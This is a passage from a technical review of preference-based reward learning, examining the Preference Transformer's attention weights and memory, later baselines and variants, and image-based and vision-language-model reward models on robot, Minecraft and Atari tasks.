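The weights change how much a person's answer corrects the reward at each step. In the standard model, the correction is $p - y$ at every step of the first clip. In the Preference Transformer, it is $w_t(p - y)$ at step $t$, so the middle step in the example receives three times the correction of its neighbours. Training also adjusts the weights, so it can raise a preferred clip's score either by raising the rewards or by moving weight towards steps whose rewards are already high.

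Comparisons constrain only the product of each weight and its reward. The middle step contributes 1.2 to the score, but a weight of 0.3 and a reward of 4.0 would contribute the same amount. The labels alone therefore don't determine whether a moment has a high reward or just a large attention weight.

### What the agent receives

After training on the comparisons, the reward model labels the play that the agent learns from. For each step, it takes the last 100 states and actions, including the current ones, and outputs $\hat r_t$. The agent receives this reward without the weight.

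The weights would be awkward to use here because, during live play, they would depend on steps that have not happened yet. In recorded play, the same step would have a different weight in every clip that contained it.

As a result, the agent maximises a different quantity from the one the model fitted to the comparisons. Suppose a second three-step clip has a reward of 0.8 at every step. Its score is 0.8 whatever the weights are. The first clip scores 1.12, so the model predicts that people prefer it 58 per cent of the time. But the unweighted rewards add up to 1.6 in the first clip and 2.4 in the second, so the agent, ignoring discounting, would choose the second.

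Dropping the weights makes sense if they describe only which moments a viewer notices, because the agent should do well at inconspicuous moments too. But if they capture part of what the viewer values, the agent loses that part. Kaufmann and colleagues note the more general problem that reward learning fits a function to comparisons, but the agent uses that function for something else, which can lead to a worse policy.

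Kim and colleagues suggest using the weights in reinforcement learning as future work, but they did not compare agents trained with and without them. Their agents did well on most of the tasks with the unweighted reward, so the mismatch evidently did not stop them from learning those tasks, but how much it reduced their performance is unknown.

The amount of history also differs between training and use. In a 100-step training clip, the first predicted reward depends on one step and only the last depends on all 100. When the model computes rewards for the agent's play, its input is nearly always 100 steps long, and it uses only the last output. The agent therefore relies mostly on predictions made from all 100 steps, which are only 1% of the predictions in training.

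The model cannot use anything more than 100 steps old. At Atari's 15 agent steps per second, 100 steps would cover 6.7 seconds, so the model could take into account a key picked up three seconds ago but not one picked up a minute ago. An LSTM has no such fixed limit, although in practice it may forget earlier steps.

### An agent without memory

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, object to another part of the design, training an ordinary agent on a history-dependent reward. They call this "theoretically inconsistent" because the learning algorithm assumes that reward depends only on the current state and action. Early and colleagues had avoided this problem by giving the agent the LSTM's hidden state.

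In an appendix, Kim and colleagues report trying a similar but much simpler approach, adding the previous step's predicted reward to the agent's input. With the Transformer reward, the average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in a maze task and from 83.7 to 76.9 in walking and hopping tasks. Scores with an LSTM reward fell too. Kim and colleagues suspect that the cause was the learning algorithm's settings, which its developers had tuned for agents without memory. A single number also holds little information about 100 steps, so this result is weak evidence of how a fuller memory would have worked.

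### Tests with human comparisons

The main experiments cover three groups of tasks. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. In the locomotion tasks, a one-legged robot called Hopper and a two-legged one called Walker2d must move to the right. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm lifts a cube or puts a drink can in a bin. The agents learned offline from recorded play, using the implicit Q-learning algorithm.

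Kim and colleagues made the comparisons themselves because they wanted labels from people who knew the tasks well. They made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons for each collection of recordings, which took at most ten minutes in most cases and one to two hours in the rest. The written instructions included criteria other than progress. In AntMaze, for example, a labeller was to mark down a robot that had fallen or was walking away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the robot in the other clip.

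All three reward models learned from the same comparisons. The memoryless one was a small two-layer network, and the LSTM used the skip-connection design of Early and colleagues with a larger hidden state. The next table shows the average scores, with eight runs for each collection. It includes results with a synthetic oracle, which Kim and colleagues call a scripted teacher. For AntMaze and locomotion, a score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches an expert. For manipulation, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

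| Tasks | Labels from | True reward | Memoryless | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | People | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| AntMaze | Oracle | 58.8 | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Locomotion | People | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Locomotion | Oracle | 84.4 | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Manipulation | People | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Manipulation | Oracle | 78.6 | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

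With human comparisons, the Transformer had the best average in all three groups and the best score on nine of the 12 collections. Its lead was largest in AntMaze, where it had the best score on all four collections.

Most of the Transformer's lead over the memoryless model in the locomotion average comes from one collection of Hopper recordings. On that collection, the memoryless model scored 11.6, the LSTM 57.9 and the Transformer 84.5, and the first two models' scores varied greatly between runs. Without it, the lead falls from 21 points to about 4. In manipulation, the differences are also small, and the memoryless model did best on one of the two cube-lifting collections.

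Memory alone did not consistently improve performance. In AntMaze, the LSTM scored twice as high as the memoryless model on one of the four collections, about the same on another, and lower on the two with the larger maze. In manipulation, it also scored lower on average than the memoryless model.

Kim and colleagues also compared the trained AntMaze agents by eye, without knowing which reward each agent was trained on. They preferred the agents trained on the Transformer's reward, but they skipped pairs in which both agents had failed equally, and they had also supplied the training labels.

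### What the synthetic oracle changes

When the oracle provides the preferences, a history-dependent reward model should have no advantage, because the true reward in these tasks depends only on the current state and action. In locomotion, the advantage was almost zero, and the LSTM scored highest. In AntMaze, however, the Transformer scored nearly twice as high as the memoryless model.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the Transformer uses history to produce a reward that is easier to learn from, even if the labels don't depend on history. This is plausible, but it weakens their original argument. If the Transformer also does better in AntMaze when the labels reflect neither memory effects nor special attention to striking moments, its advantage with human labels is not good evidence that these affect how people judge clips. Tao and colleagues had similarly found that recurrent networks helped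 agents even when no information was missing.

The memoryless model lost 17 points in locomotion when human labels replaced the oracle's, while the Transformer gained almost 4. Kim and colleagues found that people and the oracle often disagreed. In one AntMaze pair, the oracle chose the robot nearer to the goal, while the person chose the other because the first was lying on its back. Human labels can be harder for a simple model to fit. But a robot's orientation is part of its current state, so a model can penalise this position without memory.

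### The double backflip

Kim and colleagues also taught Hopper to do two backflips in a single jump, a task with no true reward. The agent learned by acting in the simulator, not from recordings. The researchers answered 100 comparisons in each of three rounds and retrained a larger version of the Transformer after each round. The agent learned the double backflip, while an agent trained with a memoryless reward did not.

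This test comes closest to needing memory. A robot that has turned once and a robot that has turned twice can be in nearly the same position, so a reward for the second turn must depend on how many turns the robot has already made. However, the evidence consists of videos, with no success rates. Height and speed might also differ between the two turns, so a state that includes them could help identify the turn without memory.

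### Memory and weighting together

The Preference Transformer differs from the memoryless model in its memory, weights, and network type and size. It differs from the LSTM in its weights and network. Kim and colleagues did not test a Transformer with equal weights or a memoryless network with learned weights, so their experiments cannot show which change helped.

"Preference Transformer" examines the weights directly in one successful and one failed AntMaze clip. The weight rose sharply at important events, such as when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over, while the predicted reward rose as the robot approached the goal and stayed low after it flipped. The weight and the reward seem to play separate roles in these clips, but two examples are weak evidence. A high weight also does not prove that the event decided anyone's choice, just as heat maps of Atari screens do not prove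 what an agent responds to.

### States and actions, not Atari screens

The Preference Transformer receives both the state and the agent's action at every step. Kim and colleagues tested it on short lists of measurements, not images, and the eye-tracking study is their paper's only link to Atari play. In a passage on image inputs and Atari, Kaufmann and colleagues cite it as an example of a Transformer-based model for cases where the reward model receives only observations, which could easily mislead readers about its inputs.

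An observation-only version for Atari would leave out the action vectors and replace the linear layer for states with a convolutional encoder. Images would make it much harder to train, as they would an LSTM. Later researchers built image-based versions.

### Retuning the memoryless model

Hejna and Sadigh retested the memoryless model on the same human comparisons for locomotion and manipulation. They tuned its training carefully and added random sub-sections of each clip as training examples, which they say a history-dependent model cannot use. They took the Transformer's scores from the original paper.

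| Tasks | Memoryless, original | Memoryless, retuned | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 62.4 | 87.8 | 83.7 |
| Manipulation | 72.8 | 79.7 | 74.7 |

The retuned model beat the Transformer on five of the eight collections, which suggests that much of the original gap came from a weak baseline. In a separate test, Hejna and Sadigh found that a memoryless reward model does worse when trained for too few or too many steps, so such a baseline is easy to underrate.

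The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody retuned the Transformer in the same way. Hejna and Sadigh also left out AntMaze, where it had done best, so their results don't affect its lead there. On the other two groups of tasks, though, there is little reason to think its extra complexity was necessary.

Hejna and Sadigh count 2.94 million parameters for the Preference Transformer, 509,000 for the LSTM and 348,000 for the memoryless model, including the agent's own networks. Their own method has no reward network and uses 279,000. If the agents' networks are the same size in each case, subtracting these 279,000 leaves about 2.66 million parameters for the Transformer reward model and about 70,000 for the memoryless one, which is close to the size of the 2017 Atari network.

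Their method uses the comparisons to fit the agent's estimates of long-term value, and gets the reward for each step by subtracting one estimate from another. It also scored higher than the Transformer's published results on five of the eight collections.

### Is the benchmark a good test of rewards?

AntMaze and the locomotion tasks come from D4RL, a widely used set of recordings for offline learning. Some researchers now avoid D4RL because an offline agent learns to stay close to the behaviour in its recordings, and if that behaviour is good, the agent may do well even with a wrong reward. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) chose other tasks because of this "survival instinct".

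The objection applies more to a high score than to a difference between scores. In AntMaze, all the agents learned from the same recordings with the same algorithm, but their average scores ranged from 20 to 49, so the reward clearly mattered. On the better Walker2d recordings, all three learned rewards gave scores between 108 and 111, so we can learn almost nothing about their quality from those scores.

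Yang and colleagues reuse human comparisons from the Preference Transformer's data for a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen. Their method first learns a general representation of the recordings without labels, then uses the comparisons to find the behaviour people want, without fitting a separate reward model. It scored 70.2 and 89.0 on two collections of pen recordings, against 76.3 and 75.1 for an older method that also has no separate reward model. Some research has thus moved away from separate reward models, but Yang and colleagues did not run the Preference Transformer on this task, so it is unclear how it would compare.

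### Fewer comparisons, harder tasks

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoided D4RL for the same reason and used eight robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, another common benchmark, with 100 or 200 comparisons and five runs each. The Preference Transformer did worse than the memoryless model on seven of the eight tasks with 100 comparisons and on six with 200. On the "sweep" task, it never succeeded, while the memoryless model succeeded 40 per cent of the time with 100 comparisons.

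Gao and colleagues suggest that the Transformer was too complex for so little data. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the Transformer's average improved with more comparisons and the memoryless model's did not, which fits this explanation.

Their own method comes closer to testing weighting without memory. It keeps the memoryless reward network but multiplies each step's reward by a weight before adding up the clip. The weights do not come from the comparisons. They depend on the distance $d_t$ between a step and the most similar step in one expert demonstration:

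$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j/\tau}}.$$

The setting $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour steps that resemble the expert's. If $\tau$ is very large, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to the memoryless model. The table gives the average success rates over the eight tasks.

| Comparisons | Memoryless | Preference Transformer | Memoryless with expert-based weights |
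|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 34% | 62% |
| 200 | 42% | 39% | 69% |

Weighting can evidently help a lot without memory. But the weights add information from an expert that the other two models did not have, so the result does not show that weights learned from comparisons alone, like those of the Preference Transformer, would help as much.

Gao and colleagues also found that the memoryless model predicted almost the same reward at every step of a clip. The Transformer's predictions varied more but still differed substantially from the true rewards. Gao and colleagues argue that the Transformer's attention weights are hard to interpret because it learns them only from labels for whole clips.

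In a small test with 200 human comparisons per task, the Transformer succeeded 19 per cent of the time at closing a box and 39 per cent at sweeping an object into a hole. The expert-based weights succeeded 56 and 70 per cent of the time. The test did not include the plain memoryless model, so it does not show whether the Transformer would have beaten that model with human labels.

### Taking importance from another network

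Verma and Metcalf (2024) criticise the Preference Transformer in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* for tying the importance weights to a particular kind of reward model. They also write that nobody had extended it to agents that learn while acting, although the backflip experiment had done this.

They take importance from a separate Transformer, which learns to predict the next state from the states and actions before it. The steps that receive the most attention in that prediction count as important. The reward model can then be any network. It still fits the comparisons with a plain sum, but an extra loss pulls each step's reward towards its share of the clip's total:

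$$\text{target}_t = \alpha_t \sum_{j} \hat r_j,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the importance of step $t$. The agent maximises the same kind of unweighted sum that predicts the comparisons, so the mismatch in the Preference Transformer does not arise.

Every target in a clip has the same sign as the clip's total reward, which is a drawback when some steps were mistakes. For example, rewards of 0.1, 2.0 and −0.5 add up to 1.6, so importances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give targets of 0.32, 0.96 and 0.32. The extra loss then pulls the third reward from −0.5 towards 0.32, even though that step may have been a mistake.

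Verma and Metcalf report that their agents recovered on average 20 per cent more reward on Meta-World and 15 per cent more on a set of simulated movement tasks than the methods they compared against, which did not include the Preference Transformer. Gao and colleagues later tried the same kind of extra loss with their expert-based weights. On three tasks with 200 comparisons, the extra loss gave success rates of 33 to 38 per cent, while a simple weighted sum gave 48 to 75 per cent. Gao and colleagues think the extra loss conflicts with the comparison loss. They did not test Verma and Metcalf's importance weights.

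### Uncertain labels and later outcomes

Another variant deals with wrong labels. In *PEARL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) note that the Preference Transformer needs hundreds of human labels for each task, and they try to reuse labels from an already labeled task. Their method matches clips from the old task to clips from the new one and transfers the preferences. Some of the transferred labels are bound to be wrong, so the reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each reward instead of a single number. The variance represents uncertainty where labels conflict.

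*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) lets the reward depend on the future instead of the past. In its example, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that ends well 10 per cent of the time and badly otherwise. The comparisons happen to include two in which a successful gamble beats the safe action, but only one in which the safe action beats a failed gamble. A memoryless model then learns that the gamble is better. The Preference Transformer could make the same mistake, because its reward for the gamble cannot depend on the outcome. Its weights could, however, move some of the credit to the outcome itself.

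To avoid this, their reward model scores an action together with a summary of the next few steps. A Transformer produces the summary, using a mask that hides earlier steps instead of later ones. When the model labels play for the agent, it averages the reward over the futures that are likely according to the unlabelled recordings. If a successful gamble is worth 1 and a failed one −1, the average is

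$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.8,$$

so the agent learns to play safe.

After the averaging, the reward depends only on the current state and action, as ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms assume. The reward therefore cannot replace a memory of the past.

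## Sequence models and pretrained encoders tested on images

When a reward model's only input is pixels, its encoder has to learn from the comparisons to detect objects such as the ball or the key, and the rest of the network has to learn which of them matter. The LSTMs of Early and colleagues and the original Preference Transformer avoided the first task because their inputs were coordinates or joint measurements. For images, researchers have tried pretraining the encoder on other data and giving the network input from more than one moment. Few of their experiments changed only one of these, so the evidence for either is limited.

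### Sparing the Atari network from learning to see

Ibarz and colleagues used pretrained layers from a network trained on CIFAR, a collection of small labelled photographs, and saw slight gains in a few games. The gains may have been small because photographs of cats and lorries have little in common with Atari frames, where a ball can be two pixels wide.

Training became unstable when the reward model shared weights with the agent, and also when it started from a copy of the agent's weights. The team do not explain why. It is possibly because the agent's features depend on the rewards it has received, so the reward model's errors affect those features and return to the reward model through the shared or copied weights.

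The team's third idea was to use the frames that nobody had judged, which make up more than 99 per cent of a run. They tried a semi-supervised method, which learns from labelled and unlabelled examples together. It keeps a running average of the network's past weights and, without needing labels, trains the current network to match the output of the averaged version even when random noise alters the input. The method hardly reduced the number of comparisons required and made training less stable.

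Ibarz and colleagues suspect that reward may not change smoothly enough with the image. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but in Pong, moving the ball a couple of pixels at the edge of the court can determine whether a point is scored. Training the network to ignore small changes could therefore be harmful.

They give no scores for these attempts, so readers can't easily judge how small the gains were or whether more tuning would have helped. Abramson and colleagues later successfully started a reward model from an agent's weights, but their agent had first learned from human play, and they had about five million human marks.

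### Crowd comparisons for five Atari games

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected human feedback for 30 tasks, including the Atari games Boxing, Breakout, Enduro, Pong and Q\*bert. They hired about 100 people with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. Each received instructions and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers mixed in some comparisons that experts had judged, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a trial on a driving task, the examples and the filter raised agreement with experts to 98 per cent.

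The team collected 2,000 comparisons for each Atari game and trained a convolutional reward model on them. Its three convolutional layers have 32, 64 and 64 filters, while the 2017 network had four layers of 16. On the usual 84 × 84 screens, without padding, both networks produce a 7 × 7 grid, with 64 values at each position in the newer network and 16 in the older one. The team's reward models for robot measurements use a function that keeps their output between −1 and 1. The Atari version omits this function because it made training on images unstable.

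The agents then learned offline from recordings of another agent partway through its training. Yuan and colleagues avoided recordings of expert play because an agent can learn to play well from those by imitation, without a learned reward. The table shows average scores over three runs.

| Game | True reward | Synthetic comparisons | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
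| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Q\*bert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

Human comparisons gave a higher average score than synthetic ones in all five games. The paper concludes that they are consistently better, but only Breakout shows a clear gap. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. The Q\*bert results also suggest a gap, but scores with synthetic comparisons varied widely.

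Yuan and colleagues think that people notice details that the score leaves out. This is plausible for Breakout, where a person can prefer the clip with the better-placed paddle even if no brick breaks in either clip. In 2018, however, human comparisons gave worse results than synthetic ones in the same game, so they do not seem to have a general advantage in Breakout.

These experiments show that a convolutional network can learn a useful reward from 2,000 crowd comparisons in several Atari games. The team tested only one kind of reward network on Atari, so the results don't show whether a longer history would have helped.

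### The Transformer comparison without images

Yuan and colleagues built a Transformer reward model based closely on the Preference Transformer's code, but they compared it with a memoryless network only on robot measurements. Both networks learned from the same crowd comparisons. Yuan and colleagues then trained agents on the resulting rewards with three offline learning algorithms: implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kim and colleagues had also used; conservative Q-learning (CQL); and TD3+BC, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation. A score of 100 again means performance equal to an expert's.

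| Tasks | IQL: memoryless | IQL: Transformer | CQL: memoryless | CQL: Transformer | TD3+BC: memoryless | TD3+BC: Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 73.3 | 69.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| AntMaze | 55.9 | 56.1 | 37.1 | 50.1 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| Robot hand | 49.3 | 54.1 | 40.2 | 42.2 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The Transformer has the higher average in eight of the nine pairs, but its lead depends heavily on the learning algorithm. In locomotion, it is 20 points ahead with TD3+BC and 4 points behind with IQL, although both used the same comparisons. Most of its lead on the robot-hand tasks with IQL comes from one set of hammering recordings, on which the memoryless model's scores varied enormously between runs.

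The AntMaze result with IQL is the most informative, because the Preference Transformer had originally done best there. Kim and colleagues had reported 49.4 for the Transformer and 20.2 for the memoryless model. On the four collections from medium and large mazes, the closest match to that test, Yuan and colleagues obtained averages of 51.1 and 51.7 for the two models. Their memoryless model was an ensemble of three larger networks, and their labels came from different people, so it is unclear which change closed the gap. Hejna and Sadigh had shown that a well-tuned memoryless model could match the Transformer elsewhere, but they had left out AntMaze. This result suggests that it can do so in AntMaze too.

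The Transformer showed no large, consistent advantage in the simpler setting that would support expecting it to improve an Atari reward model. It may well behave differently on images, where it would have to learn from features that are still changing.

### Pretrained encoders on robot images

In robotics, some reward models now start from an encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) used such an encoder, ResNet18, on rendered images of simulated robots. They mainly aimed to choose informative comparisons by tracking uncertainty in the reward model's weights. The computation their method requires grows with the cube of the input size, so they could not apply it to raw pixels.

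A clip of 10 colour pictures contains

$$10 \times 84 \times 84 \times 3 = 211{,}680$$

numbers. ResNet18 turns each picture into 512 features, and averaging these over the clip leaves just 512 numbers. The researchers first trained the whole network on 150 comparisons. They then froze the encoder and updated only a small network on top of it as more comparisons arrived.

This input covers 10 steps but does not preserve their order. If $e_t$ is the list of features at step $t$ and $f$ is the small network, the clip's score depends only on

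$$f\!\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} e_t\right).$$

In the treasure game, if the agent picked up the key and reached the treasure within one clip, the average would contain traces of both events. The small network could then learn to reward the combination, which a sum of separate rewards cannot do. But it would give the same score if the agent reached the treasure before picking up the key.

On three robot tasks with images, the method predicted new comparisons about as well as an ensemble of separately trained networks, and better than a method based on dropout. All three methods used similar pretrained encoders, so the experiment does not show whether pretraining helped. It also measured only predictions, not the behaviour of agents trained on the reward. In earlier experiments, agents had often performed poorly even when the reward model's predictions were accurate.

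Zhou and Biyik ran a separate test without images, using human comparisons labeled by crowd workers from *Uni-RLHF*. None of their five methods predicted these labels well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers judged by different standards, a problem that a better image encoder would not fix.

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, offer a more suggestive result about transferring an encoder. Their reward has two parts,

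$$\hat r = r^0 + r',$$

where $r^0$ is a rough reward available before training and the comparisons train only the correction $r'$. The rough reward can be a hand-written formula, a formula written by the language model GPT-5, or a network that has learned from demonstrations. A program answered the comparisons from the true reward.

In two robot-arm tasks with images, the version with demonstrations did best and came close to an agent trained on the true reward. The researchers had trained its rough reward on 100 demonstrations and then reused the encoder in the agent's training, which they think probably helped. But the demonstrations also supplied a better rough reward than the two formulas, which could use only the robot's own position and the initial layout of the scene and so could not track an object once it moved. Either advantage could explain the result. Even if the encoder was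 responsible, it may have helped by improving the agent's vision rather than the reward model's.

The study also found that results depend on how a pretrained reward network is reused. Cao and colleagues tested this on a button-pressing task, which the paper lists among those with measured positions. When they continued training the demonstration-based reward on comparisons, the agent's success rate stalled at 20 per cent. It reached 100 per cent when they kept that reward fixed and trained only a correction. They attribute the stall to the sudden change of training objective, which can damage what a network has already learned. A pretrained encoder could be damaged in the same way if all its weights are trained on a few comparisons.

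### One image, two images or sixteen

Some recent image-based methods replace the human annotator with a vision-language model, which often judges single images instead of clips. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose single images for *VLM-AR3L* because they consider these models less reliable on videos or longer image sequences in complex scenes, though they give no measurement of this. On pairs of single images, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model they tested, gave the intended answer 70 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

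They train two reward networks on these labels. One scores the current image alone. The other compares it with an image from 16 steps earlier and outputs 1 for progress, −1 for a setback and 0 if the comparison is inconclusive. It outputs 1 only if it picks the newer image as better in both input orders. The agent's reward is the average of the two outputs after they are scaled to the same range.

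A test called RingWorld shows why one image can be too little. The agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. Suppose the loop has four positions with scores $u_1$ to $u_4$. An agent that receives the score of its current position does best by stopping at the highest one. Rewarding the change in score, as in the Playhouse, does not help either, because a full lap then earns

$$(u_2-u_1)+(u_3-u_2)+(u_4-u_3)+(u_1-u_4)=0$$

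in either direction. A network that sees two images does not need a single score for each position. It can give 1 for every clockwise step, so a lap earns 4. In the experiment, the agent failed with the one-image reward and learned the task with the two-image reward.

A standard Atari stack of four frames would also show which way the agent is moving, so RingWorld is evidence for using more than one frame, but not for using more than four.

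The next table gives success rates on four tasks in the building game Minecraft. CLIP and MineCLIP are pretrained networks that measure how well images match a written goal, and they are not trained on comparisons here. MineCLIP was pretrained on Minecraft videos and uses a Transformer to combine the last 16 frames. RL-VLM-F is an older method that learns a reward for single images from comparisons made by a vision-language model.

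| Task | CLIP, one image | MineCLIP, 16 images | RL-VLM-F, one image | VLM-AR3L, one and two images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 59% | 11% | 53% | 85% |
| Milk a cow | 37% | 31% | 50% | 95% |
| Shear a sheep | 40% | 20% | 47% | 70% |
| Hunt a cow | 2% | 9% | 29% | 52% |

The last two columns come closest to a test of whether history helps, since both methods used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the labeller and VLM-AR3L adds the comparison with an earlier image. VLM-AR3L did better on all four tasks. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because the rates come from only three training runs, with five test episodes at each run's best point.

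Chen and colleagues varied the time between the two images and found no significant difference. MineCLIP, which has the longest history in the table, did worse than CLIP on three of the four tasks. The two networks also differ in size and training data, so this is a poor test of history length, but it shows that a Transformer over 16 frames does not guarantee a useful reward.

RL-VLM-F also does not settle whether pretrained encoders help. Its reward network for Minecraft started from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18, but the experiments that isolate parts of the system vary the labeller, the form of the reward and its settings, not the encoder.

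Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, also use single images, but they ask the vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five of them at once. They train the reward model with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best image, then the best of the rest, and so on. If three images have predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

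$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0}\approx 0.67\times0.73\approx0.49.$$

A ranking of five images implies ten pairwise comparisons, so each query yields more information. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the best setting reached an average final success rate of 86 per cent.

However, none of that extra information concerns the past. The system samples the images at random from all stored play, so they can come from different attempts and moments. The labeller has no information about what happened before each image, so its rankings cannot teach a reward model to use a longer history. Katkuri and colleagues mention that other work partly remedies this by drawing the path taken onto the final image. This shows part of the history in one picture, as a marker for the key would in the treasure game.

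### Atari rewards learned without comparisons

Two other lines of research apply Transformers to Atari frames and use predicted or learned rewards. World models such as UniZero learn to predict how a game will continue, including the reward, so that the agent can plan ahead. They learn the reward from the game's own score. VIPER, a method from 2023, doesn't use the score. It trains a video-prediction model on recordings of expert play, then rewards an agent for producing screens to which the model assigns high probability.

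World models and the recurrent agents of Hausknecht and Stone both learn from the game's exact rewards rather than from human comparisons. Exact rewards carry far more information than a few thousand comparisons, so the success of these methods is only weak evidence that a Transformer reward model could learn from comparisons.

### The closest test on Atari

OPRIDE, the offline method from 2026, comes closest to a direct test because its Transformer reward model learned from human comparisons of Atari play. It shows that such a model can work on Atari pixels with only 750 comparisons per game, but its scores don't measure the Transformer's effect separately from the effects of the method's other changes.

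A controlled test would give a frame-stack network and a recurrent or Transformer network the same comparisons, convolutional encoder and agent. Neither the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues nor the reported OPRIDE scores include such a pair. Much of the material already exists, since *Uni-RLHF* provides reusable human comparisons for five Atari games and code for both a convolutional and a Transformer reward model. But those five games may not show a benefit from memory, because four complete frames usually contain everything that matters in them. The test would need at least one game in which the reward depends on something that has left the screen, and clips long enough for the human judges to have seen it.
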